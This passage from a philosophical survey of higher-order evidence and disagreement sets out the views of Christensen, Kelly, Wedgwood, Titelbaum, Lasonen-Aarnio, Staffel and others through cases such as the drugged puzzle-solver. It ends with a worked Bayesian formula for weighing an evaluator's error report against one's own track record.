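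Kelly thinks that Independence is unnecessary. On his account, a person who learns that an expert disagrees can't use their own conclusion to dismiss the expert, because their total evidence no longer supports that conclusion. Christensen asks why the evidence no longer supports it, and compares two maths tests with the same question: what is 2.5 × (9 − 3)?

The first test is multiple choice, and the examiners placed the right answers at random among five letters. Before reading the question, a candidate should have a credence of 0.2 that the answer is C, which says 15. Then the candidate does the sum and becomes almost certain of C. In the second test, the candidate writes 15 in a blank and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes people get such sums wrong four times in five while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks the candidate's credence in 15 should fall to about 0.2.

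Each candidate has a sum that entails the answer and a statistic that points to 0.2. The sum far outweighs the statistic in the first test but not in the second, where confidence should follow the statistic. Independence explains this, because the second statistic is about the reasoning that would have allowed the sum to count. Kelly needs another explanation, because he agrees that confidence should often fall in such cases. The comparison is a weaker objection to Wedgwood, who can say that the second candidate should also stay with 15.

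### The thinker as a measuring device

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen turns the principle into a method for working out a new credence. In his case "Logic on Drugs", a source whom Alicia rightly trusts tells her that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. Alicia correctly works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and her credence in this is 0.99. If Karla was born in May, then Kayla wasn't, so both twins were.

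Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug that disrupts complicated logical reasoning about birthdays. She has taken it before. When she is highly confident of an answer under its influence, she is wrong 30% of the time, even though she feels lucid. Christensen thinks her credence should drop to around 0.7.

To get this number, Alicia sets aside how the two statements support her conclusion. She then asks how likely the conclusion is to be true, supposing that someone with her record, having taken this drug, became highly confident of it by reasoning from those statements. Christensen calls the answer a hypothetical conditional credence. It needn't be lower than the original credence. For example, someone hoping for a dry hike might put the chance of rain at 0.5, then learn that their forecasts tend to be too optimistic. They should raise that figure.

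Most of the difficulty is in saying what to set aside. Christensen sets aside only the direct support that the evidence gives to the conclusion, and keeps facts about the evidence and about how the person reasoned from it. Setting aside the evidence itself would exclude facts you need. Suppose you and a friend disagree about a restaurant bill, and you know that your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them. If the bill contains three 7s, you should be able to take that into account, but you couldn't if you had to forget the figures on the bill.

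In another of his cases, a doctor called Freny uses one blood test to rule out two diseases, the first by a simple inference and the second by complicated statistics. Then she learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical thinking. Even if she sets aside all the direct support that the test gives to both conclusions, she can sensibly stay confident about the first disease but not about the second, because a doctor who rules something out by a simple inference that the drug doesn't affect is very probably right. The test's support then counts only indirectly, through her reliability in assessing it.

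Christensen's final version also covers people who get the warning before they have formed any opinion. It starts with the credence that the direct support alone would make rational. Setting that support aside, the person's actual credence should reflect how likely the conclusion is, supposing that a relevantly similar thinker had arrived at that starting credence. Christensen refers to another thinker because the pilot who checks her altimeter first has no earlier opinion to assess. Supposing that she had formed one and forgotten it would itself suggest that something was badly wrong with her.

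We can apply the model to Ferdinand by supposing that the immune 20% always solve the puzzle and the other 80% almost never do. Setting aside the logic of the puzzle, the chance that a drugged person's confident answer is right is then about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2. If susceptible people get it right one time in 20, the chance is 0.24. Unlike the perfectly coherent volunteer in the discussion of Wedgwood, the volunteer here can't use the answer to argue that they are probably immune, so their credence that they are immune also has to stay at about 0.2.

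On this view, the volunteer must think it about 80% likely that "not a bull" is the wrong answer, even though they can see the proof that it is right. Christensen found that some people thought it obvious that the volunteer should be no more than 20% confident, some thought the volunteer should stay fully confident, and others were in between. In 2010 he said only that confidence should drop dramatically. His later principle requires only that a person's credence "reflect" the hypothetical one, which allows intermediate views, but he favours simply matching the two.

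### When a conciliationist can hold firm

Conciliationists can sometimes stay confident when someone disagrees with them. In an example from Christensen, you and a friend carefully work through the same simple addition, with pencil and with a calculator. You check your answer in a couple of ways and get 17 each time. Your friend says it is 13. Even though you had no reason beforehand to think your friend less reliable than you, you should lose hardly any confidence in your answer.

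Independence forbids you to dismiss your friend because the answer is 17. Christensen, drawing on work by Jennifer Lackey, offers a different reason for dismissing them. Two clear-headed people who really check a simple sum repeatedly will almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably muddled, careless or joking. You know you aren't, but you don't know this about your friend. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the sum, and readers can agree with your verdict even though Christensen never says what the sum was.

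The volunteer who drank the coffee can't use this defence, because it relies on knowing that you are thinking clearly, and the drug leaves people feeling normal. The defence is also much weaker in disputes between large groups. You may know that you are sober and sincere, but you can't know this in the same way about the thousands of other people on your side.

The same approach explains why you can discount the friend who says that each share of the restaurant bill is $450. You are in the same position as Freny with the first disease, because the disagreement gives you reason to doubt your mental arithmetic but hardly any reason to doubt that a share must be smaller than the bill.

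Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving have argued that people can sometimes rely on the disputed reasoning. They describe a maths test that is known to contain decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You are about to choose C when you notice that C comes from counting a 2 twice, so you switch to A. Your equally reliable friend chooses C. Arsenault and Irving think you can just say that your friend counted the 2 twice. Christensen thinks you can say this only after dismissing the disagreement on other grounds, namely that people who seem to have spotted a decoy are usually right when they disagree with people who chose it.

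To separate the two explanations, he changes the test so that it also contains an equal number of correct answers that the examiners have made to look like decoys. He also supposes that in past disputes of this kind your friend has been right as often as you. Your mathematical reasoning is the same as before, including the point about the 2, but you are no longer entitled to dismiss your friend's answer. So that reasoning can't have been what entitled you to dismiss it on the original test. This is a good controlled comparison, although it won't persuade someone who thinks that good mathematics is always enough.

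### Probability 1 and the cost of bracketing

Wedgwood points out that a valid argument's conclusion has probability 1 given its premises, whatever one learns about drugs. This is also an objection to Christensen. Schwarz illustrates the problem with arithmetic in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*. The product 23 × 17 is 391 in every possible situation, so there can't be evidence that it is something else. If people should believe things exactly as strongly as their evidence supports them, someone who has worked out this product should be certain of it whatever anyone says.

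Suppose Alicia's credence that both of her source's statements are true is 0.99. Since the statements entail her conclusion, the laws of probability require her credence in it to be at least 0.99, but Christensen recommends 0.7. She can't resolve this conflict by doubting the statements, because the drug gives her no reason to doubt her source.

Christensen accepts this consequence. He used to think that an ideally rational agent's credences would obey the laws of probability, but he told Marshall that he no longer does. He still thinks those laws correctly describe the pressure that logic puts on our credences. But a rational person can be under other pressures too, and even an ideally rational one may have to be less confident of a valid argument's conclusion than of its premises taken together.

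Schwarz offers conciliationists a better defence. They can deny that real people should match their beliefs to their evidence in this strict sense. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and when Schwarz wrote, nobody had proved or refuted it. Its probability on any evidence is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The objection therefore relies on a standard that would make every mathematician who was unsure about the conjecture irrational, which is absurd. Schwarz thinks that ideal agents who know they are ideal can ignore error reports, while the rest of us, and ideal agents with reason to doubt themselves, should take them into account. He admits that we can't say how much difference these reports should make without a good model of non-ideal rationality.

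Even so, Christensen agrees that something is lost when the perfect agent heeds a false warning. She ends up without the belief that her evidence best supports, even though she fully understands why the evidence supports it. He thinks some evidence is "rationally toxic", meaning that anyone who has it will fall short of some ideal whatever they do. In his view, this loss explains why conciliating often feels wrong. By contrast, when two equally good scientists test a drug on different, equally large groups of patients and reach opposite conclusions, nobody is tempted to tell either of them to stay confident, because each has learned of more data and neither has to set aside reasons that still look compelling.

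Skipper also thinks that Dr. Smart should become less confident of her proof, but he denies that she falls short of any ideal by doing so. He concludes that ideal rationality doesn't require logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical fact. He objects that Christensen has to give up one of two attractive principles, because Dr. Smart can't obey logic, follow her evidence about herself, and reconcile the two all at once. The principles are that rationality never requires what is logically impossible, and that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

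Skipper adds that Christensen's theory doesn't specify which requirement Dr. Smart should break, and that if he repaired this, his view would hardly differ from Skipper's own. The first objection seems unfair to Christensen's 2010 paper, which argues that heeding the warning is rationally required in some such cases, even though it means breaking a requirement. His comparison with promises bears on the second. Someone may rightly break a promise to talk to a friend's plants in order to relieve someone's suffering, but that doesn't show that promises have no value. The remaining disagreement is about whether Dr. Smart has lost anything, and it doesn't affect how confident she should be.

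### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

In her 2025 draft *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Miriam Schoenfield looks for a way to lower confidence without breaking the laws of probability. She describes a cargo pilot with a problem like the Sunday scientist's. Ground control wrongly believes the pilot is short of oxygen and calls to tell her so. Before take-off, she thought that certain gauge readings would make it very likely that she could reach Los Angeles, whatever the state of her brain over the Atlantic. Judged by what she thought then, the most accurate policy is to ignore the call.

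Instruments do not raise this difficulty. Suppose your credence in a claim is p, and an instrument that is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false, indicates that it is true. Your new credence should be pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)). If p is 0.5 and r is 0.9, your credence rises to 0.9. If you then learn that the instrument does no better than chance, r becomes 0.5 and the formula gives your original credence, p. Someone who learns that their colour vision is unreliable can revise their confidence that a wall is red in the same way.

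So perhaps the pilot should treat her own judgement as evidence, like an instrument reading. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that the gauges support "enough fuel", becomes more confident when she finds herself judging that they do, and returns to 0.5 after the call. This obeys the laws of probability, but Schoenfield finds a flaw. If the pilot should start at 0.5 about what the gauges support, then, given a plausible principle linking beliefs about the world to beliefs about what is rational, the gauges alone should leave her at 0.5 about the fuel, which means they don't support either answer. If she realises this, she can't sincerely judge that they support "enough fuel", so she has no such judgement to use as evidence.

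Schoenfield sketches a way out by distinguishing the credences we would report within a few seconds from those we would reach after reflection. In forming her quick opinion, the pilot treats her reflective opinion as an expert's until she hears about the oxygen. Her uncertainty is about where her own reflection would lead, rather than what rationality requires. Schoenfield offers this as a model of what she herself does when she backs down, and doesn't claim it fits an ideal agent.

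In Christensen's model, as in the instrument model, Alicia treats herself as a measuring device. Christensen says, though, that the two statements about birthdays completely support her conclusion and that she has to set this support aside. This avoids the flaw in the instrument model, but he has to accept credences that break the laws of probability.

### Doubts that spread

Independence works best when a warning is about one part of a person's thinking. The pilot's calculation may be unreliable while a simpler thought ("I may be short of oxygen, so I'll stick to the original flight plan") is still trustworthy. In Christensen's hardest case, a researcher called Hui takes a drug that disrupts both ordinary logic and the reasoning needed to allow for the effects of drugs. If she goes with her first impression because she can't trust anything more complicated, she is already using the warning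 to decide what to believe. Christensen has no idea what she should believe, and he doubts that a theory has to provide an answer.

His example of Isaac is more worrying because it is so ordinary. Isaac loathes his country's president and is convinced that the man is a habitual liar. He realises that his loathing may have distorted this judgement. The loathing may also distort his estimate of how large that distortion is, as well as his view of the people who disagree with him. He should probably lower his confidence further, but to say how far, he would have to assess how reliably he assesses his own reliability. Christensen doesn't know where this stops. He told Marshall that, after trying pretty hard, he still has no formulation of Independence that he is happy with.

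### Philosophers who disagree with conciliationism

Many excellent philosophers reject conciliationism, and they know the arguments as well as its defenders do. The view therefore implies that its own defenders shouldn't be very confident of it. Christensen admits this to Marshall, and also that he is probably a bit more confident of the view than it implies he should be.

He denies that this makes the view false. He compares it to a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you come to believe something after thinking about it casually for a few minutes while high. Then you learn that 100 people who are smarter than you, better informed and sober have each thought about it long and hard and independently rejected it. According to Minimal Humility, it isn't rational for you to keep believing it. Hardly anyone would dispute that. But if you had come to believe Minimal Humility itself in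 this way, and those 100 people had rejected it, then by its own standard it wouldn't be rational for you to keep believing it. Any sensible principle about taking one's own possible errors into account will undermine itself in some imaginable situation.

This shows that a principle can be true even if following it would sometimes mean not believing it. But Minimal Humility undermines itself only in a far-fetched story, whereas conciliationists really do have many able critics. A conciliationist who follows the view consistently will be unsure whether to follow it, and therefore unsure how far to lower their confidence after the next error report.

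## Positions that separate the conclusion from the judgement about the reasoning

On Wedgwood's view, the immune volunteer can rationally think, "Ferdinand is not a bull, but I am probably not justified in believing that." Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that you are not justified in believing it. "Akrasia" is the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether the news of the drug should change the volunteer's opinion about Ferdinand or their opinion about their own reasoning.

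Wedgwood seems to have changed his mind about the ban on akrasia. Titelbaum notes in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that Wedgwood accepted a version of it in 2007 but by 2012 was defending a view that conflicts with it.

### What an akratic person could infer

The akratic volunteer sounds a little like someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining." This resemblance is a reason to be suspicious of akrasia, but a better argument against it is based on what an akratic person could go on to infer.

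Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* retells a case from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. A detective called Sam correctly works out that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague then points out that he is badly short of sleep, which has often led him to make mistakes. Suppose Sam stays confident that Lucy did it but also comes to believe that the case file doesn't support this. Evidence that points away from the truth is misleading, so he should conclude that the file is misleading. But he was only told that he was tired, and nobody has suggested that anyone planted a clue or lied to him.

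It gets worse if Sam does this repeatedly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Horowitz argues that an akratic person could build up a splendid track record by counting each conclusion they have kept as a success. Eventually they could dismiss the possibility that anything was ever wrong with their reasoning. The volunteer's case shows how fast this can happen. The perfectly coherent volunteer who became about 83% confident of being immune after one puzzle would reach 99% after keeping a correct answer to a second, although nobody has marked either answer. (This assumes that a susceptible person's chances on the two puzzles are independent.)

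Elga had already made a similar objection about disagreement. If you side with yourself in every dispute with a friend who reasons as well as you do, you can count up the disputes and conclude that your friend is the worse reasoner.

Someone who defends akrasia could say that the volunteer may not count unmarked answers as successes. But that rule looks very similar to Christensen's Independence principle, and its defender would need to explain why the volunteer may rely on the reasoning to form an opinion about Ferdinand but not about whether they got the puzzle right.

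Still, akrasia does seem rational in some unusual cases. In one, from Timothy Williamson, Chloe glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, though she can't see its position that precisely. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, the rational response is a credence of 0.5 in its true position and 0.25 in each adjacent position. Chloe responds this way. But she can work out that if the hand is at 19 or 21, her credence in 20 should be only 0.25. Her best estimate of the credence she should have in 20 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. Her actual credence is 0.5, and she seems right to keep it.

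According to Elga, the conflict arises because a perfectly rational observer of the clock would not know that their own credences were the rational ones. He thinks Chloe should defer only to the credences such an observer would have after learning this. The credences for a hand at 20 are rational only if the hand is at 20, so if Chloe and the observer both knew that these were the rational credences, they would both be certain of 20 and would no longer disagree.

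The volunteer isn't in Chloe's position, because they know exactly what the two statements about bulls are. Horowitz allows akrasia when people can expect their evidence to point towards falsehoods, and nothing about the coffee suggests that the evidence in logic puzzles does this. Other philosophers think her condition is too narrow.

Conciliationists can't condemn all akrasia either. Christensen holds that his principles about error reports still apply to people who have good reason to doubt those principles. Someone who doubts the principles but follows them will lower their confidence while suspecting that doing so is irrational. Elga tries to avoid this by exempting such principles from the doubts they recommend about everything else.

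### Titelbaum: the judgement about the reasoning must give way

Titelbaum thinks akrasia is irrational whenever people know what their evidence is and what they believe, so he sets aside cases like the clock. From this he argues that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". Most false beliefs can be rational, since a careful person can believe a misleading weather forecast, but he holds that no evidence can make it rational to have a false belief about what rationality requires.

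His shortest argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that someone's situation requires them to believe p but also permits them to believe that they must not believe p. Then some permitted set of attitudes includes that second belief. If the set leaves out the belief in p, it lacks something the situation requires. If it includes the belief in p, the person is akratic. Either way the set has a rational flaw, so it isn't permitted, which contradicts the supposition.

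This doesn't yet show that the volunteer should keep the answer, because a conciliationist can accept the proof and say that, after the news of the drug, the situation no longer requires belief in "not a bull". Skipper argues this way from a closely related result in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*. He shows that if beliefs should fit the evidence and akrasia is irrational, then evidence that decisively supports a belief can't also support thinking that it doesn't support that belief. He then argues that error reports affect what the total evidence supports by changing which conditional beliefs are rational. On his approach, the volunteer should no longer hold the belief. So people who agree that akrasia is irrational can still disagree about whether the volunteer should keep the answer.

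Titelbaum can rule out the conciliationist's answer only if his thesis also covers other situations, including the volunteer's situation before the news. To support this, he considers the rule "believe what a trustworthy source tells you". Suppose a trustworthy source says that it is never rational to believe testimony. Someone who follows the rule will believe this, and will then think that this belief is irrational because it came from testimony. So the rule needs an exception for testimony that contradicts it.

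Titelbaum argues that one exception isn't enough. Suppose the source instead says, "Either it is never rational to believe testimony, or you have no hands." This doesn't contradict the rule about testimony. But you can see your hands, so by ordinary logic you again conclude that it is never rational to believe testimony. Following three sensible rules, about testimony, perception and logic, has led you to reject one of them. Titelbaum's solution is that no rule ever permits a false belief about what rationality requires, in your own situation or any other. He thinks it would be arbitrary to limit this to your own situation, because whatever lets you work out what rationality requires there should also work for other situations.

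Titelbaum then applies this to two equally good reasoners, Greg and Ben, who do the same sum, which only Greg gets right. Most people think Greg should become less confident when he hears Ben's answer, and surely he should give way if a thousand excellent mathematicians agree with Ben. But the mathematicians would also tell Greg that the figures in the sum entail their answer, and it would be odd for him to trust them about the answer but not about the entailment, which is what they are experts on. If he believes them about the entailment, he has a false belief about what those figures, taken alone, required him to conclude. Titelbaum infers that Greg may not defer even to a thousand mathematicians, and so may not become less confident because of Ben's answer either.

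Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument. Titelbaum agrees that it feels preposterous to tell Greg to keep his answer when a thousand experts disagree, and he thinks this is the strongest objection to his view. He is less troubled by the question of how Greg could know that he is the one who got the sum right. His rule covers what people should do if they reasoned correctly, and he says such a rule doesn't have to help them find out whether they did. The entailment was clear enough for Greg to see before he met Ben, and it still is after he hears Ben's opinion.

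Titelbaum's thesis covers only truths that people can know without observation, such as what a set of statements entails. It doesn't cover whether the coffee contained a drug. So the volunteer can rationally believe, even falsely, that they are susceptible, but can't rationally believe that the two statements fail to support "not a bull". This combination is strange for someone who suspects that they can't do logic, but it isn't akratic.

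Declan Smithies agrees with Titelbaum about ideally rational people, who he thinks can never have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. But he accepts that akrasia may be the best response available to ordinary people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his reason is that they don't track what their evidence supports reliably enough to be justified in trusting their own judgement about it.

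### Letting the belief and the doubt both stand

Level-splitters accept the akratic combination. They hold that the volunteer's belief about Ferdinand should depend on the two statements about bulls alone, and that the news of the drug should affect only what the volunteer believes about their own reasoning. Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio have defended versions of this position, and Wedgwood's view of the drug case is also a level-splitting one.

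Weatherson's best-known example is about action. Frances rightly thinks that she may lie to prevent a serious crime, until some brilliant Kantian professors persuade her that lying is always wrong. Then a man with an axe arrives and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson says that she should lie, because lying is right here, but that she should believe lying is wrong, because she has excellent expert testimony. If what we should do can differ from what we should think we should do, perhaps what we should believe can also differ from what we should think we should believe.

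Titelbaum replies that every reason Frances has to believe the professors is also a reason to act as they recommend. For example, they have thought hard about such cases and have often been right. If those reasons are strong enough to change her opinion about lying, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also affect what it is rational for her to do. This is a fair reply to the example, which stipulates that she should lie, but it doesn't refute level-splitting in general.

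In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues for the view by trying to make the alternative work. If evidence of a flaw in your thinking always counts against the resulting belief, then good reasoning isn't enough to justify the belief. You must also lack strong evidence that you reasoned badly. The volunteer then seems to be under two correct rules that conflict. One requires them to believe what follows from the statements, and the other requires them to give up beliefs they reached through suspect reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio considers three ways to deal with the conflict.

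- A single master rule could give the right response to every possible situation. It would be far too complicated for anyone to follow, and familiar rules of inference would turn out to be only approximations to it. A trusted expert might also tell you that its verdict on your present situation was wrong.
- The volunteer could be in a real dilemma and fall short whatever they do. But defenders of this idea, including Christensen, usually add that lowering confidence is the better failure. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it better, since neither rule contains the answer.
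- A further rule could decide which of the two takes priority. But the volunteer might get evidence that this rule is wrong, or that they are misapplying it. They would then need another rule above it, and so on without end, unless some rule is immune to such evidence.

If some rule has to be immune to evidence that it is flawed, the ordinary rules of logic might be immune too. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be perfectly rational even when its holder has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. She denies that this gives people contradictory instructions, because recommending that someone believe a rule is flawed is different from recommending that they stop following it.

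Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, accepts that her main argument is powerful against theories that treat justification as a matter of following rules. But other theories aim only to say what makes a belief justified. They don't have to give instructions, just as a theory of what knowledge is doesn't have to tell people how to get it. The full account of error reports can therefore be too complicated to follow without this being a problem for such theories.

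Conee also answers the point about the trusted expert. Suppose a chart lists the correct attitude for every situation, and an oracle tells you that its entry for your present situation is wrong. The oracle's word may seem to count against any entry, so that no chart could be correct. Conee compares the chart to a list of simple facts that you are not thinking about. If someone showed you a fact from the list, you would start thinking about it, but the list would not have been wrong, because showing you the fact changed your situation. Likewise, the oracle's testimony becomes part of your situation once you hear it, and the entry for that situation in a correct chart would already reflect the testimony.

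The theories that Conee defends count against the volunteer's belief. If someone has good enough reason to think they are incompetent at assessing their evidence, and nothing counters that reason, the justified response is to withhold judgement. But Conee finds it plausible that some claims are so clearly true that people can reasonably disregard an expert who denies they are justified in believing them. The answer to the puzzle about Ferdinand may be nearly that clear to a sober person. Conee's reply to Lasonen-Aarnio seems right as far as it goes, but it keeps the claim that the volunteer's belief is unjustified by giving up the idea that the theory must guide the volunteer. Someone who wants to know what to do after an error report will also need something else.

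### Justified, but still open to criticism

Level-splitters have to explain why it seems so wrong for the volunteer to carry on as if nothing had happened. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that people who ignore such warnings deserve criticism. She calls them unreasonable because they show dispositions, or settled tendencies to respond in certain ways, that are bad for gaining knowledge or true beliefs. A disposition can be bad even if it does no harm on a particular occasion. For example, a driver who never looks before changing lanes drives badly even on an empty road.

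She developed this idea in a 2020 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it with the difference between judging an act by its results and judging it by the rule behind it, since a bad rule can sometimes produce a good outcome. The immune volunteer who keeps the answer responds correctly to the statements about bulls, but also shows a tendency to disregard what looks like a conclusive reason to change their mind. In many other cases, such a reason will be real. If 100 volunteers had this tendency, about 80 would end up defending a wrong answer.

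The criticism depends on the volunteer being unable to acquire a better tendency. The ideal tendency would be to ignore misleading warnings and heed accurate ones, but immune and susceptible volunteers hear the same announcement and feel equally clear-headed, so people can't feasibly train themselves to do this. The criticism would not apply to a human or artificial agent that could reliably tell the difference.

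Distinguishing "rational" from "reasonable" explains most of what conciliationists find objectionable about the stubborn volunteer, without denying that the statements support the answer. But it gives the volunteer two assessments and no obvious way to choose between them. Someone asking whether to stay confident isn't helped much by hearing that it would be rational but unreasonable. A conciliationist might also say that "reasonable" is all they ever meant by "rational", in which case much of the disagreement is about a word. The level-splitter can answer that the word matters when we ask whether the volunteer had good grounds for the answer, which they did.

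### Weighing the evidence and the report together

Kelly's later total-evidence view is more moderate than the steadfast view he argued for in his first paper on disagreement. On this later view, what you should believe after an error report depends on both your original evidence and the report, and neither automatically cancels the other. Once Greg and Ben have compared answers, they have the same total evidence, because each knows the sum and the other's answer. So they should end up with the same opinion. If the original figures still count for something, that opinion will be closer to Greg's than to Ben's, so Ben will have to change his mind more than Greg.

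Kelly objects that rationality would be too easy if people only had to set the original evidence aside. Ben could get the sum wrong, hear that Greg disagrees, move to the midpoint between their views and be fully rational despite his mistake. Christensen replies that Ben still did one step badly, and that someone who did every step properly is more rational overall. That seems correct, but it concerns Ben's whole performance, and Kelly can still object that the figures in the sum make no difference to what Ben should end up believing.

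Kelly's view also avoids Elga's argument about people who always side with themselves. Titelbaum reports Kelly's reply that the argument works only against a view on which both parties should stick to their answers, and Kelly thinks Ben must not stick to his. Titelbaum adds that his own argument about the thousand mathematicians still applies to Kelly, who agrees that enough experts should change Greg's mind.

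The main difficulty is saying how much each part of the evidence should count. In the Ferdinand case, the ordinary rules of probability give the entailment all the weight, so the volunteer needn't lower their confidence at all. If the entailment should count for less because the volunteer may have misjudged it, we need a rule for how much less, and Independence was meant to supply one. Lord and Sylvan, in *Suspension, Higher-Order Evidence, and Defeat*, are sympathetic to moderate views but complain that most of them have been "light on the details".

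### Going back to the question

Lord and Sylvan look for the missing details in the nature of suspending judgement. They start with two attractive principles that seem to clash when the volunteer hears about the drug:

1. If you have a conclusive reason to believe something, it can't be irrational to believe it for that reason.
2. If you have a strong, undefeated reason to think that you lack sufficient reason to believe something, you must not believe it.

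According to Lord and Sylvan, these conflict only if we also assume that facts which entail a claim always give anyone aware of them a decisive reason to believe it. They reject that assumption. In their view, the news of the drug does not change the support for "not a bull", but it gives the volunteer a separate reason to suspend judgement.

A reason to leave a question open needn't be evidence about the answer. You might have good evidence that a sandwich contains no peanuts and still have reason to leave the question open before giving the sandwich to a child with a peanut allergy. Lord and Sylvan mention a similar idea from Mark Schroeder, who holds that high stakes can count against a belief without weakening the evidence for it. They apply their proposal to belief and suspension rather than credences, so it doesn't determine how confident the volunteer should be that Ferdinand is a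 bull.

Staffel also thinks that an error report reopens the question. She starts from a problem for conciliationists. In her version of the restaurant case, Claire correctly works out that each person owes $25, while Mallory gets $27. Conciliationists tell Claire to become less confident. But her evidence doesn't support 50% confidence in $25, for example, because the bill and the tip entail that each person owes $25, and both women know that these figures determine an exact amount. A belief is normally well founded only if the evidence supports it and the person holds it on that basis. The evidence doesn't support Claire's reduced confidence, and although it supports her old confidence, she would no longer be holding that on the basis of the evidence. Paul Silva accepts the uncomfortable result that nothing she could believe would be well founded.

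Staffel avoids this problem by distinguishing two roles that an opinion can play. A terminal attitude is the conclusion of someone's reasoning, and they treat the question as settled. A transitional attitude is one they hold while still working on the question. A detective who suspects the butler but still wants to check the train times has a transitional attitude. On Staffel's "unmooring" view, if you are told that you may have reasoned badly, you are no longer justified in treating your opinion as a conclusion, though you may still be justified in holding it provisionally. On this view, Claire should redo the sum, preferably by a slightly different method, and Sam should take a nap and then go back to the file.

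Of these views, this one best describes what sensible people do. Claire wouldn't normally stay 50% confident about a lunch bill indefinitely. The view also agrees with one side that the evidence still supports the original answer, and with the other that the report still matters. It makes akrasia seem much less odd, because there is nothing strange about leaning towards an answer while thinking you aren't yet entitled to it.

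Calling the attitude transitional is less helpful when someone has to act before they can check. A pilot who hears that she may be short of oxygen must decide whether to divert, and she will rely on some degree of confidence to do so, whether or not she regards it as provisional. The label doesn't settle whether that confidence should be low, as conciliationists will say, or should match what the gauges support, as steadfasters will say.

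### Tired scientists

Scientists routinely discount results because of how they were obtained. In *Higher-Order Evidence in Science*, Justin (2024) argues that this practice is a problem for both steadfasters and level-splitters. He imagines Max, a doctoral student who tests a new antibiotic against an existing one on two rows of Petri dishes. She sets up the dishes late in the evening, under time pressure, at the end of a 10-hour shift. The next day, she sees no difference between the rows and concludes that the new compound is no better. Then she reads that researchers working in such conditions botch half of their experiments. She did not in fact botch hers, but she has no way to check.

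It seems that a steadfaster must tell Max to ignore the article, and that a level-splitter must tell her to keep her conclusion while believing she is too unreliable to draw it. Justin argues that people who reject the force of higher-order evidence would also have to call some standard scientific practices irrational. His examples are the evaluation of evidence in systematic reviews, which collect and grade the studies on a question, and null hypothesis significance tests, which researchers use to judge whether a result could easily have come about by chance. He claims only that this shifts the burden of proof onto defenders of the two views, not that it refutes them.

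The Max example may not be a strong objection to these positions, though. Max's tiredness matters because she may have put the wrong compound in a dish, and that would matter just as much to a well-rested colleague reading her results. So the article seems more like news of a faulty instrument than like news of the drugged coffee, which gives a sober friend no reason for doubt. Titelbaum explicitly allows for ordinary defeat of this kind. He says, for example, that learning that a sample is biased can change what it is rational to infer from it.

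The same reply covers much of what reviewers do when they mark down a badly run trial, since they are judging how the data were produced. A better test would be a reviewer who grades the trials correctly and then learns that reviewers as tired as she is usually grade them wrongly. Most research teams would probably ask someone else to grade the trials again. A steadfaster can call this a sensible precaution, but must also hold that the first reviewer need not be any less confident in her grades.

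### Verdicts on the Ferdinand reasoner

The table gives each position's verdict on the immune volunteer after the news about the coffee.

| Position | The answer "not a bull" | What to believe about the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood | Keep | It may be rational to think it was probably bad |
| Titelbaum (right reasons) | Keep | The statements do support the answer, and it would be irrational to believe otherwise |
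| Level-splitting, including Lasonen-Aarnio | Keep, though she would criticise the volunteer for ignoring the warning | It was probably bad |
| Kelly (total evidence) | Lower, by an amount that depends on all the evidence | It may have been bad, but the statements still count in its favour |
| Christensen | Lower, to about 0.2 | It probably led to a wrong answer |
| Theories that Conee defends | Suspend, unless something counters the warning | It is too doubtful to rely on |
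| Lord and Sylvan | Suspend | It may have been bad, although the support for the answer is unchanged |
| Staffel (unmooring) | Suspend as a settled conclusion; hold an opinion only provisionally | Leave it open and check again |

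## Working out how likely the report is to be right

The volunteer who drank the coffee was given a statistic and could use it to decide how confident to be. An evaluator who just says "there's a mistake in your reasoning" gives no such figure, so an agent who wants to weigh the report properly has to estimate how likely it is to be true. The agent can do this without relying on the disputed reasoning, as Christensen's Independence principle requires.

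### The formula

The agent needs three numbers:

- s, how often its own reasoning on problems of this kind is sound
- c, the catch rate, which is how often the evaluator reports an error when the reasoning is flawed
- f, the false alarm rate, which is how often the evaluator reports an error when the reasoning is sound

These should come from cases that someone other than the agent has marked. If the agent marks the evaluator's past reports itself, it may count every disagreement as a false alarm, which is the mistake Elga warned about.

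A report can arise in two ways. The reasoning may be sound and the evaluator may object anyway, which has probability s × f. Or the reasoning may be flawed and the evaluator may catch it, which has probability (1 − s) × c. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first by the total:

probability that the reasoning was sound, given a report = sf / (sf + (1 − s)c)

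Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of such reasoning is sound, and that the evaluator has an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate. Out of 100 pieces of reasoning, the evaluator will report a flaw in 9 of the 90 sound ones and 8 of the 10 flawed ones. So after a report, there is still a 9/17, or 53%, chance that the reasoning is sound. Reports from an evaluator that looks fairly good are wrong slightly more often than right here because the agent makes so few mistakes. If the false alarm rate were 40%, the chance that the reasoning is sound would be 82%. With the original evaluator and an agent whose reasoning is sound only half the time, it would be 11%.

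The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the reasoning was sound, after the report, are the odds before it multiplied by f/c. In the first example, odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by 1/8 become 9 to 8.

### What a bare challenge is worth

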